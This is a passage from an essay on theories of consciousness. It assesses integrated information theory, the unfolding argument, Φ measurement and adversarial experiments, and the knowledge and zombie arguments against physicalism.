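- **Fusion:** two connected spots make up a larger spot that includes both and nothing else. Otherwise space would seem fragmented.

A grid of units with two-way connections between neighbours has a cause-effect structure with the same properties. The simplest case is a row of five units, A to E. Barrett and colleagues explain that a continuous stretch such as ABC forms a distinction because dividing it would break a link. A and C without B do not form one, because they have no direct link to break. Of the row's 31 subsets, only the 15 continuous stretches qualify, and they overlap as spots do. For example, ABC includes AB, while ABC and BCD are connected through BC and fuse into ABCD. Each stretch also has its cause and effect over the same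 units, which corresponds to reflexivity. A two-dimensional grid gives the structure of a visual field, and the early visual areas of the cortex are connected in roughly this way.

This account derives several features of spatial experience from one simple pattern of connections, which is a real achievement. It does not show by itself why the pattern should feel like anything. Stretches of a garden fence also include, connect and fuse with one another, but nobody thinks the fence experiences space. Proponents of IIT can reply that stretches of fence are not causal distinctions within a complex. That reply relies on the claim that such distinctions are identical to experience, which the account of space cannot establish without further evidence.

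### Why time seems to flow

Someone who hears the last word of a sentence still has a sense of the words before it. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti et al., 2024) explains this feeling with a directed grid, whose simplest form is a chain of units connected in one direction. The experience consists of "moments", which include, connect and fuse with one another as spots do. But each moment seems to point away from itself, from now towards what has just passed.

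The one-way connections create this asymmetry. In an example from Grasso and colleagues, units C, D and E together have their cause over D and E but their effect over C and D. The cause is nearer the "now" end of the chain and the effect is nearer the "then" end. When two moments connect, the effect of one overlaps the cause of the other, so one feels earlier.

The theory explains the feeling of succession by a single state of the chain, not by a succession of brain events. In principle, one such state could contain the whole feeling of a phrase passing. The length of the felt present should then depend on how many units the chain has.

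A chain with only one-way connections would have a φs of zero on its own, because no signal returns to its start. Comolatti and colleagues therefore assume that the chain is part of a larger complex, which must contain other routes back to the chain's start. Their account takes a conscious system as given and explains how time feels to it.

### Colour

Work on colour is much less advanced. People can tell that red is more like orange than like blue, but they cannot break the redness of red down into distinctions and relations. Grasso and colleagues use the term "narrow qualia" for qualities like this that introspection cannot divide any further. Tye's narrow sense of "qualia" is different and refers to qualities that represent nothing.

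Since introspection provides no structure to match, Grasso and colleagues propose to start from the brain instead. They argue that if the theory succeeds for space, time and objects, one may infer that a colour is also a structure, even though it doesn't seem to be one. They suggest that this structure, which they call a "kernel", comes from a "clique", a small group of densely connected units, such as the groups of colour-sensitive cells that recur across the visual cortex. Researchers would calculate the kernel's form and use it to predict how interventions should change the colour a person sees. Hendren and colleagues add that ratings of how similar colours look could help to constrain the answer.

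Nobody has yet carried out this programme. Grasso and colleagues call their proposal for colour a speculation and an open research programme, and they note that the structures are still prohibitively difficult to calculate. No one can say which kernel is red, which is green, or what feature of a kernel would make it look like either colour.

The theory's success with space and time only weakly supports extending it to colour. Anyone would expect a structural theory to capture extension and succession, because much of what people can say about them concerns how parts are arranged. Redness seems to have no parts, which is why philosophers so often choose it as their example of a quale.

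## Whether integrated information is the right description, and whether it is functional

IIT could fail to explain redness and still be right about which systems are conscious. On that subject it conflicts with computational functionalism, because φs depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and two systems that do the same things can differ in this respect. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, call this the difference between "being" and "doing". Their example is a single dot on a blank screen. A person and a machine with a camera can both find the dot and look straight at it, but the person also experiences an extended space around it, full of places where the dot might have been. The machine's success at the task is no evidence that it experiences anything similar.

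### A computer that simulates four logic gates

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) compares pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system is a basic computer that simulates the other. One simulated system, PQRS, has four logic gates, and the computer simulating it has 117. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which defends IIT, PQRS is a single complex, while the computer as a whole has a φs of zero. Some parts of the computer, such as its clock and memory registers, are tiny complexes, but their cause-effect structures would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) gives Φ as 391.25 ibits for PQRS and less than 6 for the computer.

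Findlay and colleagues conclude that, if IIT is true, a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in their brain, without having the person's experience. Tononi and Christof Koch drew the same conclusion earlier in *Consciousness* (2014), noting that a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. The comparison supports their conclusion only if experience, like gravity, is not produced by simulating it. Functionalists think experience is more like multiplication, which a computer really does perform when it simulates a pocket calculator.

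The example shows what follows from IIT, so a functionalist could treat it as a reason to reject the theory. Chandaria and colleagues argue that PQRS and the computer share only their inputs and outputs, because the computer uses a different algorithm. If so, a computational functionalist could agree with IIT that they differ in experience. But computational functionalists usually allow that one machine can run another as a program, and the computer does work through PQRS's rules step by step. Anyone who counts this as carrying out PQRS's computation has to choose between computational functionalism and IIT.

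PQRS is also deterministic. Under the 2025 revision, φs is zero for any system whose next state is certain, so PQRS would not be conscious as a whole either. To make the same point under the revised definition, Findlay and colleagues would need gates that sometimes make errors.

### Whether a cause-effect structure is a functional property

IIT does not require a conscious system to have neurons. Albantakis and Tononi accept that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as a human if its causal structure were similar enough. For this reason, Chandaria and colleagues call IIT "intrinsic causal-structure functionalism". *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists IIT among the objections to computational functionalism, at the level of physical implementation. The two classifications are compatible, because what a system computes is only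 one part of its causal organisation.

The organisation has to match at the right level of detail, which in IIT is the scale with the highest φs. Imagine a copy of a brain in which a separate computer chip replaces each neuron and sends the same signals to its neighbours. The copy and the original have the same organisation at the level of neurons. But if the circuits inside each chip had a higher φs than the network of chips, the chips would contain many tiny complexes, and the copy as a whole would not be conscious. A functionalist who thinks that neuron-by-neuron duplication is enough for consciousness therefore disagrees with IIT.

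A cause-effect structure also differs from the causal roles that functionalists usually describe. For them, the role of pain includes injury as a cause and wincing as an effect. IIT considers only a system's causal power over itself and treats everything outside the system as background conditions, so on this theory what an experience is like does not depend on what it leads a person to do.

The exclusion postulate complicates the claim by Tononi and his colleagues that a cause-effect structure is an intrinsic property. Under this postulate, a set of units stops being conscious if it becomes part of a larger set with a higher φs, even if nothing inside it changes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that matter outside a system thus helps determine whether it is conscious, and the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that this is inconsistent with the theory's claim that consciousness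 is intrinsic.

IIT's view of existence is a further obstacle to calling it a kind of functionalism. Functionalists normally assume that brains exist independently and that their physical states play certain roles. According to *Only what exists can cause*, only conscious entities exist in an absolute sense, and neurons exist only relative to a conscious observer. Signorelli and colleagues see a tension in IIT because it treats experience as more fundamental than anything physical but is meant to account for experience in physical terms. A functionalist could keep the mathematics and reject this view of existence. Experience would then be a very specific pattern of internal causes, which is functional in a broad sense.

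### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use the gap between being and doing against IIT. Their argument applies to any theory on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, including Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which identifies consciousness with feedback between higher and lower sensory areas. It has four premises:

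1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rely on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any recurrent network (one with feedback loops), some feedforward network, in which signals travel in only one direction, gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The reverse is also true.
3. If two systems always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring what happens inside them.
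4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that a particular kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain's role in consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

Block's odd-or-even counting machine can illustrate the second premise. A recurrent version needs only one unit, which is on when the count is odd. At each step t, it combines its previous state s with the new input x:

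s(t) = s(t−1) ⊕ x(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. To unfold the machine for three inputs, an engineer replaces the loop with a row of separate units:

a = x(1), b = a ⊕ x(2), c = b ⊕ x(3)

For the inputs 1, 0, 1, the units take the values 1, 1 and 0, so the final answer is "even", as it would be in the recurrent machine. No signal returns to an earlier unit. But the network needs one unit for each input, so a thousand inputs would require a thousand units.

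A purely feedforward network has a φs of zero. Suppose a recurrent system reports everything an awake person would report, and IIT correctly predicts its experiences. Its unfolded, feedforward equivalent makes the same reports with no integrated information. If the equivalent is conscious, IIT is false. Doerig and colleagues argue that if defenders of IIT insist it is unconscious, no experiment could support them, and the theory is outside science.

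They also imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person would still say that they enjoyed the sound of the rain, and every hearing test would give the same results. Conversely, an engineer could insert a device with a very high Φ into a feedforward network, then add layers that undo its effect on the signal. This would raise the network's Φ as high as the engineer liked without changing its behaviour. Using a similar method, Doerig and colleagues describe a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

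### Replies to the unfolding argument

Defenders of IIT accept that feedforward equivalents exist. Albantakis and Tononi cite a 1965 theorem to show that a system without feedback can in principle perform any computation. A feedforward equivalent of a whole brain may be far too large to build, but this does not defeat the argument, which concerns what any possible experiment could show.

The premise about reports is more controversial, because IIT starts from each person's knowledge of their own experience. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that this starting point undermines itself. The axioms of IIT depend on reports as evidence of experience, but reports are not good evidence if consciousness can vary without affecting them. An unfolded copy of Tononi would state the same axioms with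 the same confidence and be wrong about itself. Herzog and colleagues conclude that IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effects. *Only what exists can cause* defends the opposite view, that conscious decisions are genuine causes of action. Defenders of IIT still have to explain why people should trust their own judgement that they are conscious if an unconscious copy would make the same judgement.

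The argument is weakest where its third and fourth premises together rule out looking inside the system. Researchers should not assume from the start that feedback indicates consciousness, but they could discover, in people whose reports they trust, that experience goes with a certain kind of brain activity. They could then use a well-supported theory of that activity to judge cases in which reports are missing or misleading. Scientists often draw such inferences from evidence about things they cannot observe directly. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, likewise argue that some of the assumptions are unwarranted and reject the method the argument prescribes for consciousness science.

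The argument may also prove too much. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe any test of a theory of consciousness in terms of two operations on a set of data, o. The theory predicts a range of possible experiences from data about the inside of the system, and the experimenter infers an experience from reports or behaviour. The theory fails the test if

inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

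that is, if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. Now replace the system with another that makes the same reports but works differently inside. The inference remains the same while the prediction changes, so the two no longer match. If predictions and inferences are independent, such a replacement would falsify almost any theory. If a theory makes them strictly dependent, for example by defining consciousness as whatever produces reports, they can never conflict and nothing could falsify it.

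Doerig and colleagues believe that global workspace theory escapes this objection because a feedforward network can also broadcast information. In their example, each layer of a simple network copies the contents of the workspace to the next, so that other processes can consult it at any stage. But a vast table listing the right response to every possible series of inputs would also match a person's behaviour, and it would have no workspace. A workspace theorist who denies that the table is conscious relies on facts about its internal structure, just as a defender of IIT does. Someone who refuses to rely on such facts is left with behaviourism, which most functionalists reject.

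A more limited version of the argument survives these replies. In human brains, feedback, integration and the ability to report experiences normally occur together. Doerig and colleagues suggest that this is because recurrent networks usually need far fewer neurons than feedforward ones, and the skull limits the brain's size. Integration could then be a good sign of consciousness in humans because it is an efficient way to carry out whatever function matters. Finding that conscious brains are more integrated would not tell us whether integration or that function is responsible for consciousness.

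### Grids with a very high Φ

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in 2014. He showed that some simple systems can have an arbitrarily high Φ, including regular grids of logic gates that do nothing anyone would call intelligent. If Φ is the quantity of consciousness, a large enough grid would be more conscious than any human. Tononi agreed with the mathematical result, as Doerig and colleagues note, but did not regard it as a refutation. He asked Aaronson to consider how much spatial structure there is in the experience of staring at a blank wall.

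Tononi could hardly have denied that the grids are conscious, because IIT uses grids to explain why space feels extended. A row of n connected units has n(n + 1)/2 causal distinctions, so lengthening the row from five units to 100 raises the number of distinctions from 15 to 5,050, and the number of relations between them also grows. The structure that IIT uses to explain this feeling therefore also makes Φ grow with the size of the grid.

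The 2025 revision only partly solves the problem, because it excludes perfectly reliable grids but not slightly unreliable ones. A grid of perfectly reliable gates now has a φs of zero because its next state is certain. But suppose that each of 100 gates independently goes into the expected state 99% of the time. The whole grid then goes into its expected state with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the new upper limit on φs is −log₂(0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 1.45 ibits.

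Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ should not be equated with a lot of consciousness. They propose describing a system's overall state of consciousness with several quantities, such as its average Φ over time, how much the contents of its experience change and how complex its cause-effect structures are. A grid in which every gate is inactive would have a high average Φ but score very low on the other two. It would experience an empty expanse, without even a sense of time, and would have no new experiences while it stayed inactive.

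This makes the implication less strange, but it gives up Albantakis and colleagues' claim that Φ measures the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues admit that it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures. The point about unchanging contents also applies only to inactive grids. If the gates kept switching on and off, the contents would change, and the defence would have to rely on the simplicity of the grid's structure.

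It is also unclear how much an implausible implication should count against a theory. Kleiner and Hoel argue that it does not refute a theory by itself, because nobody has independent knowledge of whether grids are conscious. They are right, but for the same reason nobody can confirm the implication. Whether to accept it depends on how well IIT accounts for systems whose experiences are known, which in practice means human beings.

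### Why nobody has calculated Φ for a brain

Barrett and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of their own, which is that the formulas for φs and Φ do not give a definite answer for brains. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. This works for systems without memory, in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but brains as scientists normally describe them are not like this. Suppose a researcher describes each neuron as either firing or silent. A neuron that has just fired is temporarily harder to fire again, so the probability that a silent neuron will fire depends on how long it has been silent. The description "silent" leaves this out, so the table of probabilities that IIT needs has no unique entry for that state.

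A more detailed description could include the missing information. But finding the description with the highest φs requires a value for every candidate description, including those with memory. Barrett and colleagues considered treating all possible past histories as equally likely, but the result does not always converge as the histories get longer. Continuous quantities such as a neuron's voltage cause another problem. IIT starts by treating all states as equally likely, and no such distribution exists for a quantity without fixed limits.

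Kearney (2026) reports a possible reply in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*. Recent versions of IIT distinguish fundamental causal events, which have no memory, from their physical manifestations, which may. This distinction could keep the theory consistent, but it would not help calculate Φ from neural recordings, because they capture only the manifestations.

Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system, only for small imaginary networks whose units have no smaller parts. Barrett and colleagues object when scientists describe laboratory measures of integration in the brain as approximations of Φ. Newton's answer for a rocket's path counts as an approximation because physicists can work out how far it might be from Einstein's. No formula connects the brain measures to Φ, so they are only proxies for it, as gross domestic product is for a country's standard of living. When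 researchers tried several of these measures on the same simple models, one often rose while another fell.

### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

Barrett and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong IIT. Weak IIT uses integration and differentiation to help explain consciousness in particular experimental settings, while strong IIT identifies every experience with a cause-effect structure. An experiment can support the weak version without supporting the strong one.

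The best evidence comes from the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers stimulate part of the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the scalp and record the electrical response across the head. They then measure how diverse the response is by how far a computer can compress the recording. If the response stays near the stimulated area, or if every area responds in the same way, the recording compresses easily and the index is low. The index is high only when activity spreads widely and differs from place to place, which roughly corresponds to integration combined with differentiation.

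The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in people who are awake. In 2016, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues calibrated it on 150 people who could report, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A single cut-off separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. They then applied it to patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 patients whom doctors considered minimally conscious, 36 scored as conscious, as did 9 of the 43 whom doctors considered to be in a vegetative state. Nobody could check those nine results against the patients' own reports, but the calibration gives some reason to take them seriously.

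These results are strong evidence that a brain's capacity for integrated and varied activity matters for human consciousness, and a practical success that probably would not have happened without IIT. But the index corresponds to at most two of the theory's six axioms, and researchers cannot derive it from Φ for any realistic model of a brain. Global workspace theory also predicts that activity spreads further in a conscious brain. The results therefore fit weak IIT and its rivals about equally well, and they do not test whether an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

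Kearney describes another finding with the same limitation. In networks of neurons grown in a dish, an estimate of Φ correlated strongly with a measure of how much the network was updating its predictions about its inputs (ρ = 0.879). If integration helps networks learn, we would expect this correlation whether or not integration is consciousness.

### IIT against global workspace theory

A more direct test tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, the neuroscientific version of Baars's proposal. On this theory, a content becomes conscious when activity involving the prefrontal cortex suddenly "ignites" and broadcasts it across the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, agreed the predictions and the criteria for failure in advance with supporters of both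 theories. Their co-authors included Tononi and Koch, as well as Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist.

The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography or electrodes inside the skull. The two theories made different predictions about where the contents of experience would show up, how long the activity would last and which areas would work together.

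| | IIT's prediction | Global workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The back of the cortex is enough | The prefrontal cortex is also necessary | Both areas carried information about what people saw, but the prefrontal cortex carried little about some features |
| Duration | Activity lasts as long as the image | Activity surges when the image appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back tracked the duration; the prefrontal cortex did not generally surge at the end |
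| Connections | Areas at the back stay synchronised | Sensory areas synchronise with the prefrontal cortex | Areas at the back did not stay synchronised; some frontal and visual areas did synchronise |

The missing surge is a serious problem for global workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive equipment cannot explain it, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and other areas responded clearly when it disappeared. The missing synchronisation is at least as serious for IIT, because IIT holds that connections within the conscious part of the brain determine what the person experiences. IIT's prediction about duration did better, but a theory that only located visual experience in the visual cortex would have made the same one.

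None of these predictions followed from the mathematics alone. According to *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, all three are rather peripheral to the theories, because researchers need many additional assumptions to derive a claim about neurons from a theory. For IIT, they have to assume that the main complex is at the back of the cortex, although nobody can calculate φs there, and that synchronised activity is a good sign of integration. Tononi could give up one of these assumptions and keep the axioms and the formulas. The missing synchronisation therefore doesn't refute IIT, but the prediction that succeeded also gives the theory only limited support.

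Further tests are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to compare the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Kearney also mentions a collaboration that tests IIT against active inference, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and acts to reduce its prediction errors.

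### The dispute over whether IIT is scientific

In 2025, a large group of researchers writing as "IIT-Concerned" argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. They also criticised it for implying panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists almost everywhere. Tononi and colleagues replied that the dispute was between two paradigms, one that starts from experience and one that starts from the functions of the brain.

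IIT implies an unusual form of panpsychism. According to Barrett and colleagues, it divides all of space into non-overlapping substrates of consciousness. Most are tiny and have almost no content, and only very complex arrangements of matter have experiences comparable to a human's. They suggest calling the minimal cases "proto-consciousness", partly to ease the worry that people will extend moral rights to everything. They add that every theory of consciousness has some implausible-sounding consequence. This is a fair reply to the charge of panpsychism, because a surprising theory can still be scientific.

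The more serious charge is that IIT is untestable, but its claims differ in how testable they are. The idea that conscious brains combine integration with differentiation is testable, since PCI could have failed to distinguish waking from deep sleep. The claim that an unfolded network has no experience cannot be tested on the network itself, but the same is true of any theory's claims about systems whose reports are in doubt. Unlike other theories, strong IIT depends entirely on an exact formula, which no experiment has tested because it cannot yet be applied to brains.

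Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether mathematicians can repair the formula, and they add that a repaired version would need a proof that no other formula fits the axioms equally well. The 2023 and 2025 definitions already give opposite results for two units that copy each other perfectly. Until such a proof exists, someone could accept every axiom and every experimental result so far and still doubt that consciousness is the quantity IIT defines.

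## Thought experiments about functional duplicates and missing knowledge

Integrated information theory and functionalism both identify experience with some pattern of causes, but differ on which one. Some philosophers doubt that any pattern of causes could be an experience. They support this doubt by imagining a scientist who has never seen colour, a person's physical duplicate who has no experiences, and a whole nation organised like a brain. David Chalmers used another case, in which chips gradually replace someone's neurons, to argue that any system with the right organisation has experiences.

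### Mary's room

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) first describes a man called Fred who sees a colour that nobody else can see. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and he produces the same groups again after someone shuffles the tomatoes while he is blindfolded. He explains that the tomatoes have two colours, as different as yellow and blue. Scientists could learn everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain without finding out what the extra colour is like. If surgeons then transplanted his optical system into someone else, people would say they could finally find out. Jackson concludes that they had not known everything about Fred's experience before the transplant.

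He makes the same point about ordinary colours with Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television. She learns which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, how this leads someone to say "The sky is blue", and every other physical fact about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something, and most of the non-philosophers in Gregory and colleagues' study agreed about a similar case. His argument, often called the knowledge argument, can have this form:

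1. In her room, Mary knows all the physical and functional facts about seeing red.
2. When she first sees red, she gains knowledge that she could not have worked out in the room.
3. This knowledge is information, and not just an ability.
4. Anyone who gains new information learns a fact that they did not already know in some other form.
5. Therefore, some facts about seeing red are neither physical nor functional.

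Premise 1 includes functional facts because Jackson thinks anyone clever enough could work them out from a full account of the nervous system, its history and its surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets the story in a future when scientists have discovered every physical fact, so the argument also applies to functions that nobody has yet identified.

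Jackson distinguishes his argument from Nagel's argument about bats. Physicalists can accept that only Fred can know that he himself is seeing the new colour, but Jackson objects that other people do not know about a property of Fred's experience. He also thinks that limits on human imagination are no objection to physicalism. If physicalism were true, Mary would already have the information and would not need to imagine anything.

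### Whether Mary gains only abilities

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow reject premise 3. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis 1983) argues that knowing what an experience is like consists of abilities. Someone who has tasted Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it, and use what they imagine to predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience.

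Lewis held that gaining information means ruling out possibilities. If tasting Vegemite ruled out a possibility that physics had left open, there would be two possibilities that were physically alike but differed in some other way. Lewis thought that admitting this would defeat materialism, so he denied that the taster gains any information.

Lewis describes a machine to show how someone could lack an ability without lacking information. The machine combines two devices. One stores facts and reasons with them. The other makes a template of any pattern it encounters and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. The machine might store a complete description of a pattern it has never encountered, but have no way of turning the description into a template. Exposure to the pattern would then give it a new ability but no new information. Lewis suggests that people may be rather like this.

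Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that people can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. Someone looking at a rose of a precise shade, red-17, knows what it is like to see that shade. But human memory for colour is too coarse to preserve the difference between red-17 and red-18. Once they look away, they cannot imagine exactly that shade, or reliably tell later which of the two they saw.

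Lewis could appeal to an ability that lasts only while the rose is in view, such as judging whether another sample matches it. But the natural explanation of this ability is that the person knows how the rose's colour looks, so the ability seems to depend on the knowledge. On an alternative view in *Knowing what it's like* (2023), this knowledge comes in degrees, from more exact to more approximate, so the person would keep approximate knowledge of the shade after looking away. Lewis's account fits this lasting knowledge well, but Tye's objection concerns the exact knowledge the person had while looking.

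A more general worry about premise 3 comes from some philosophers' view that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowledge of facts. If they are right, Mary's knowledge could be an ability and still be information. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* suggests that Lewis could answer this worry.

### Whether Mary learns an old fact in a new way

Other physicalists accept that Mary gains information and reject premise 4. Cicero and Tully were the same man, but someone might know that Cicero was an orator without knowing that Tully was. If they then learn that Tully was an orator, they make a real discovery, even though they already knew this about the same man under another name. Similarly, Mary might already have known about the experience of seeing red in scientific terms and gained a new way of thinking about it when she saw red, which philosophers call a phenomenal concept.

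Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are a kind of "recognitional" concept. A walker may recognise a certain kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist thinks of the same plant in theoretical terms. The walker picks out the cactus by a further property, such as its appearance. Loar thought phenomenal concepts are special because they pick out an experience directly, by means of the experience itself.

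Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, explains why Mary has to leave the room to acquire a phenomenal concept of seeing red. When a person first sees red, their visual system stores a sensory template, which they can later reactivate to think about the experience. Mary can then think "seeing red is *that* experience", using a scientific concept for "seeing red" and a phenomenal concept for "*that* experience". People are born with few of these templates, if any. If Mary had been born with the one for red, she could have activated it by imagination and had the same thought in her room.

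A physicalist who accepts this account can also explain why no scientific description of experience seems complete. According to *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, however much physical or functional information people are given, they can still intelligibly think that *this* feeling might have been absent. The physicalist's explanation is that people have two separate ways of thinking about one property.

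### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no theory of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists need. Let P be the complete physical truth about the universe, and let C be the claim that people have concepts with whatever special features the theory proposes. The argument is a dilemma:

1. If P & ¬C is conceivable, nobody can explain C in physical terms.
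2. If P & ¬C is not conceivable, C does not explain what people know about their experiences.
3. Therefore, either C has no physical explanation or it does not explain what people know.

The symbol ¬ means "not", so P & ¬C describes a world physically just like ours in which people lack the special concepts. If such a world is conceivable, physics explains the concepts no better than it explains experience.

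Chalmers supports the second premise with Zombie Mary, an exact physical copy of Mary who has no experiences. If P & ¬C is not conceivable, she must have concepts with the same special features as Mary's. When she leaves her room, she gains the ability to sort red things together, and she can think "I am in this state now". But Chalmers sees no reason to believe that she learns anything comparable to what Mary learns, because there is nothing it is like for her to see red. The special features therefore cannot explain Mary's discovery.

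Papineau accepts that people can think about phenomenal concepts either in functional terms or by using phenomenal concepts again, and he denies that either causes a problem. In the second case another gap appears, which he explains in the same way as the first. Chalmers considers this explanation regressive or circular, but Papineau is willing to repeat it for as many gaps as Chalmers raises.

Papineau says that Zombie Mary would acquire a new concept and a new thought on leaving her room, just as Mary does. People can conceive of her as knowing nothing about experience, but he believes they are then conceiving of something impossible, since a physical copy of Mary would have Mary's experiences. Murillo-Lara also objects to the second premise, but on the grounds that zombies lack a kind of mental state that people have. If sharing our knowledge requires having all of our mental attributes,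 zombies can't be used to test whether C explains that knowledge.

Papineau's reply is consistent, but it relies on the claim that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Physicalists introduced phenomenal concepts partly to defend that claim. Chalmers points out that if they have independent grounds for it, they do not need the theory of concepts, and that if they have none, the theory does not provide any. Tye, who had proposed a theory of phenomenal concepts in 2003, argued in 2009 that the idea may be confused.

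### Jackson's change of mind

In 1982, Jackson accepted that qualia have no effects on the physical world. He compared pain to a scene in a Western in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves and then the image of John Wayne's head moves. The first image seems to cause the second, but the projector and the film cause both. Events in the brain might likewise cause both the hurtfulness of pain and the attempt to avoid it, without the hurtfulness causing anything physical.

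This view makes it hard to see how Mary's discovery could be evidence for qualia. If the redness of her experience has no physical effects, it does not cause her to exclaim that she now knows what red is like. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson abandons the knowledge argument for a related reason, which is that physical causes fully explain how Mary comes to know what red is like. As a rough rule, he recommends holding no opinion that goes beyond what the best theory of its causes requires. By this rule, we should not think that Mary learns anything beyond the physical facts, so she could in principle have deduced what she learns while still in her room.

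Jackson also explains why this seems wrong. People usually have to collect information from many sources to learn about functional roles, such as whether a drug slows the progress of AIDS. Jackson came to think that experience represents, all at once, relational and functional facts about what is happening inside a person. People usually learn about intrinsic properties, such as the roundness of a ball, in this way. Mary therefore seems to learn about an intrinsic property, and since it is plainly not an intrinsic physical one, she takes it to be non-physical.

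A dualist could reply that the rule does not apply, because people know their experiences by having them, without inferring anything from what causes their opinions. But Jackson's reversal shows that anyone who accepts both the knowledge argument and the claim that physical events have only physical causes has to explain how non-physical qualities could affect what people say about them.

### Zombies

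A zombie, in the philosophical sense, is an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person that has no experiences. Tye imagines lying on a beach with a glass of wine while his zombie twin does the same. The twin processes the same light and sound and praises the wine in the same words, but there is nothing it is like for him to taste it. Jackson discussed an early argument of this type in 1982 and considered it less persuasive than his own, because some people sincerely deny that such duplicates are possible. Chalmers gave the best-known version in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). If P is the complete physical truth and Q is the truth that someone is conscious, the argument is:

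1. P & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P & ¬Q is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If P & ¬Q is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

In this argument, something is conceivable only if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case, perhaps under different laws of nature. Chalmers does not suggest that zombies actually exist or that anyone could build one.

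The third premise follows from physicalism, which holds that the physical facts settle all the others. A copy of the universe exact to the last particle would therefore have the same mountains, lakes and people. If such a copy could lack experience, then experience is something beyond the physical facts. A zombie would also have the same functional organisation as its conscious twin, so if zombies are possible, experience is not a functional property either.

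Chalmers calls physicalists who reject the first premise "type-A materialists". Some of them think that words for experiences mean certain functional roles. On that view, a functional duplicate of someone in pain is in pain by definition, and anyone who claims to conceive of a zombie has not thought the case through. Papineau reports that most philosophers now find this view unsatisfactory.

Type-B materialists, such as Loar and Papineau, accept the first premise and reject the second. Their usual example is water. Nobody could have learned by reasoning alone that water is H2O, but since it is, there could not have been water that wasn't H2O. In another example, from Tye, it is conceivable that he is an impostor, but if he is Michael Tye, he could not have been anyone else.

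The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that the comparison with water fails. When someone seems to conceive of water that is not H2O, what they have in mind is close to a real possibility, in which some other substance, XYZ, is the colourless liquid in rivers. Their only mistake is to count XYZ as water, which is easy to do because "water" would have referred to XYZ if that had turned out to be the liquid in rivers. To treat zombies in the same way, a physicalist would have to say that people are really conceiving of a world without something that merely seems like pain. But whatever feels like pain is pain. The word apparently could not have referred to anything else, so there seems to be no possibility harmless to physicalism that people could be confusing with zombies.

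Papineau answers that the word's reference seems fixed because of how phenomenal concepts work. To think about pain with such a concept, a person has to feel pain or recreate it in imagination, so the experience seems to be part of the thought. If it were, the concept could not refer to anything else, even if the person knew nothing about what pain physically is.

Papineau also thinks Kripke misdescribed the intuition. Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two men will naturally think that one could have existed without the other. In the same way, he argues, zombies seem possible because pain and brain activity seem to be two things in the actual world. He attributes this impression to a fallacy. Thinking about neurons does not involve any version of pain, so it seems to leave the pain out. But a thought can be about something without involving a version of it, just as people can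 think about measles without having measles.

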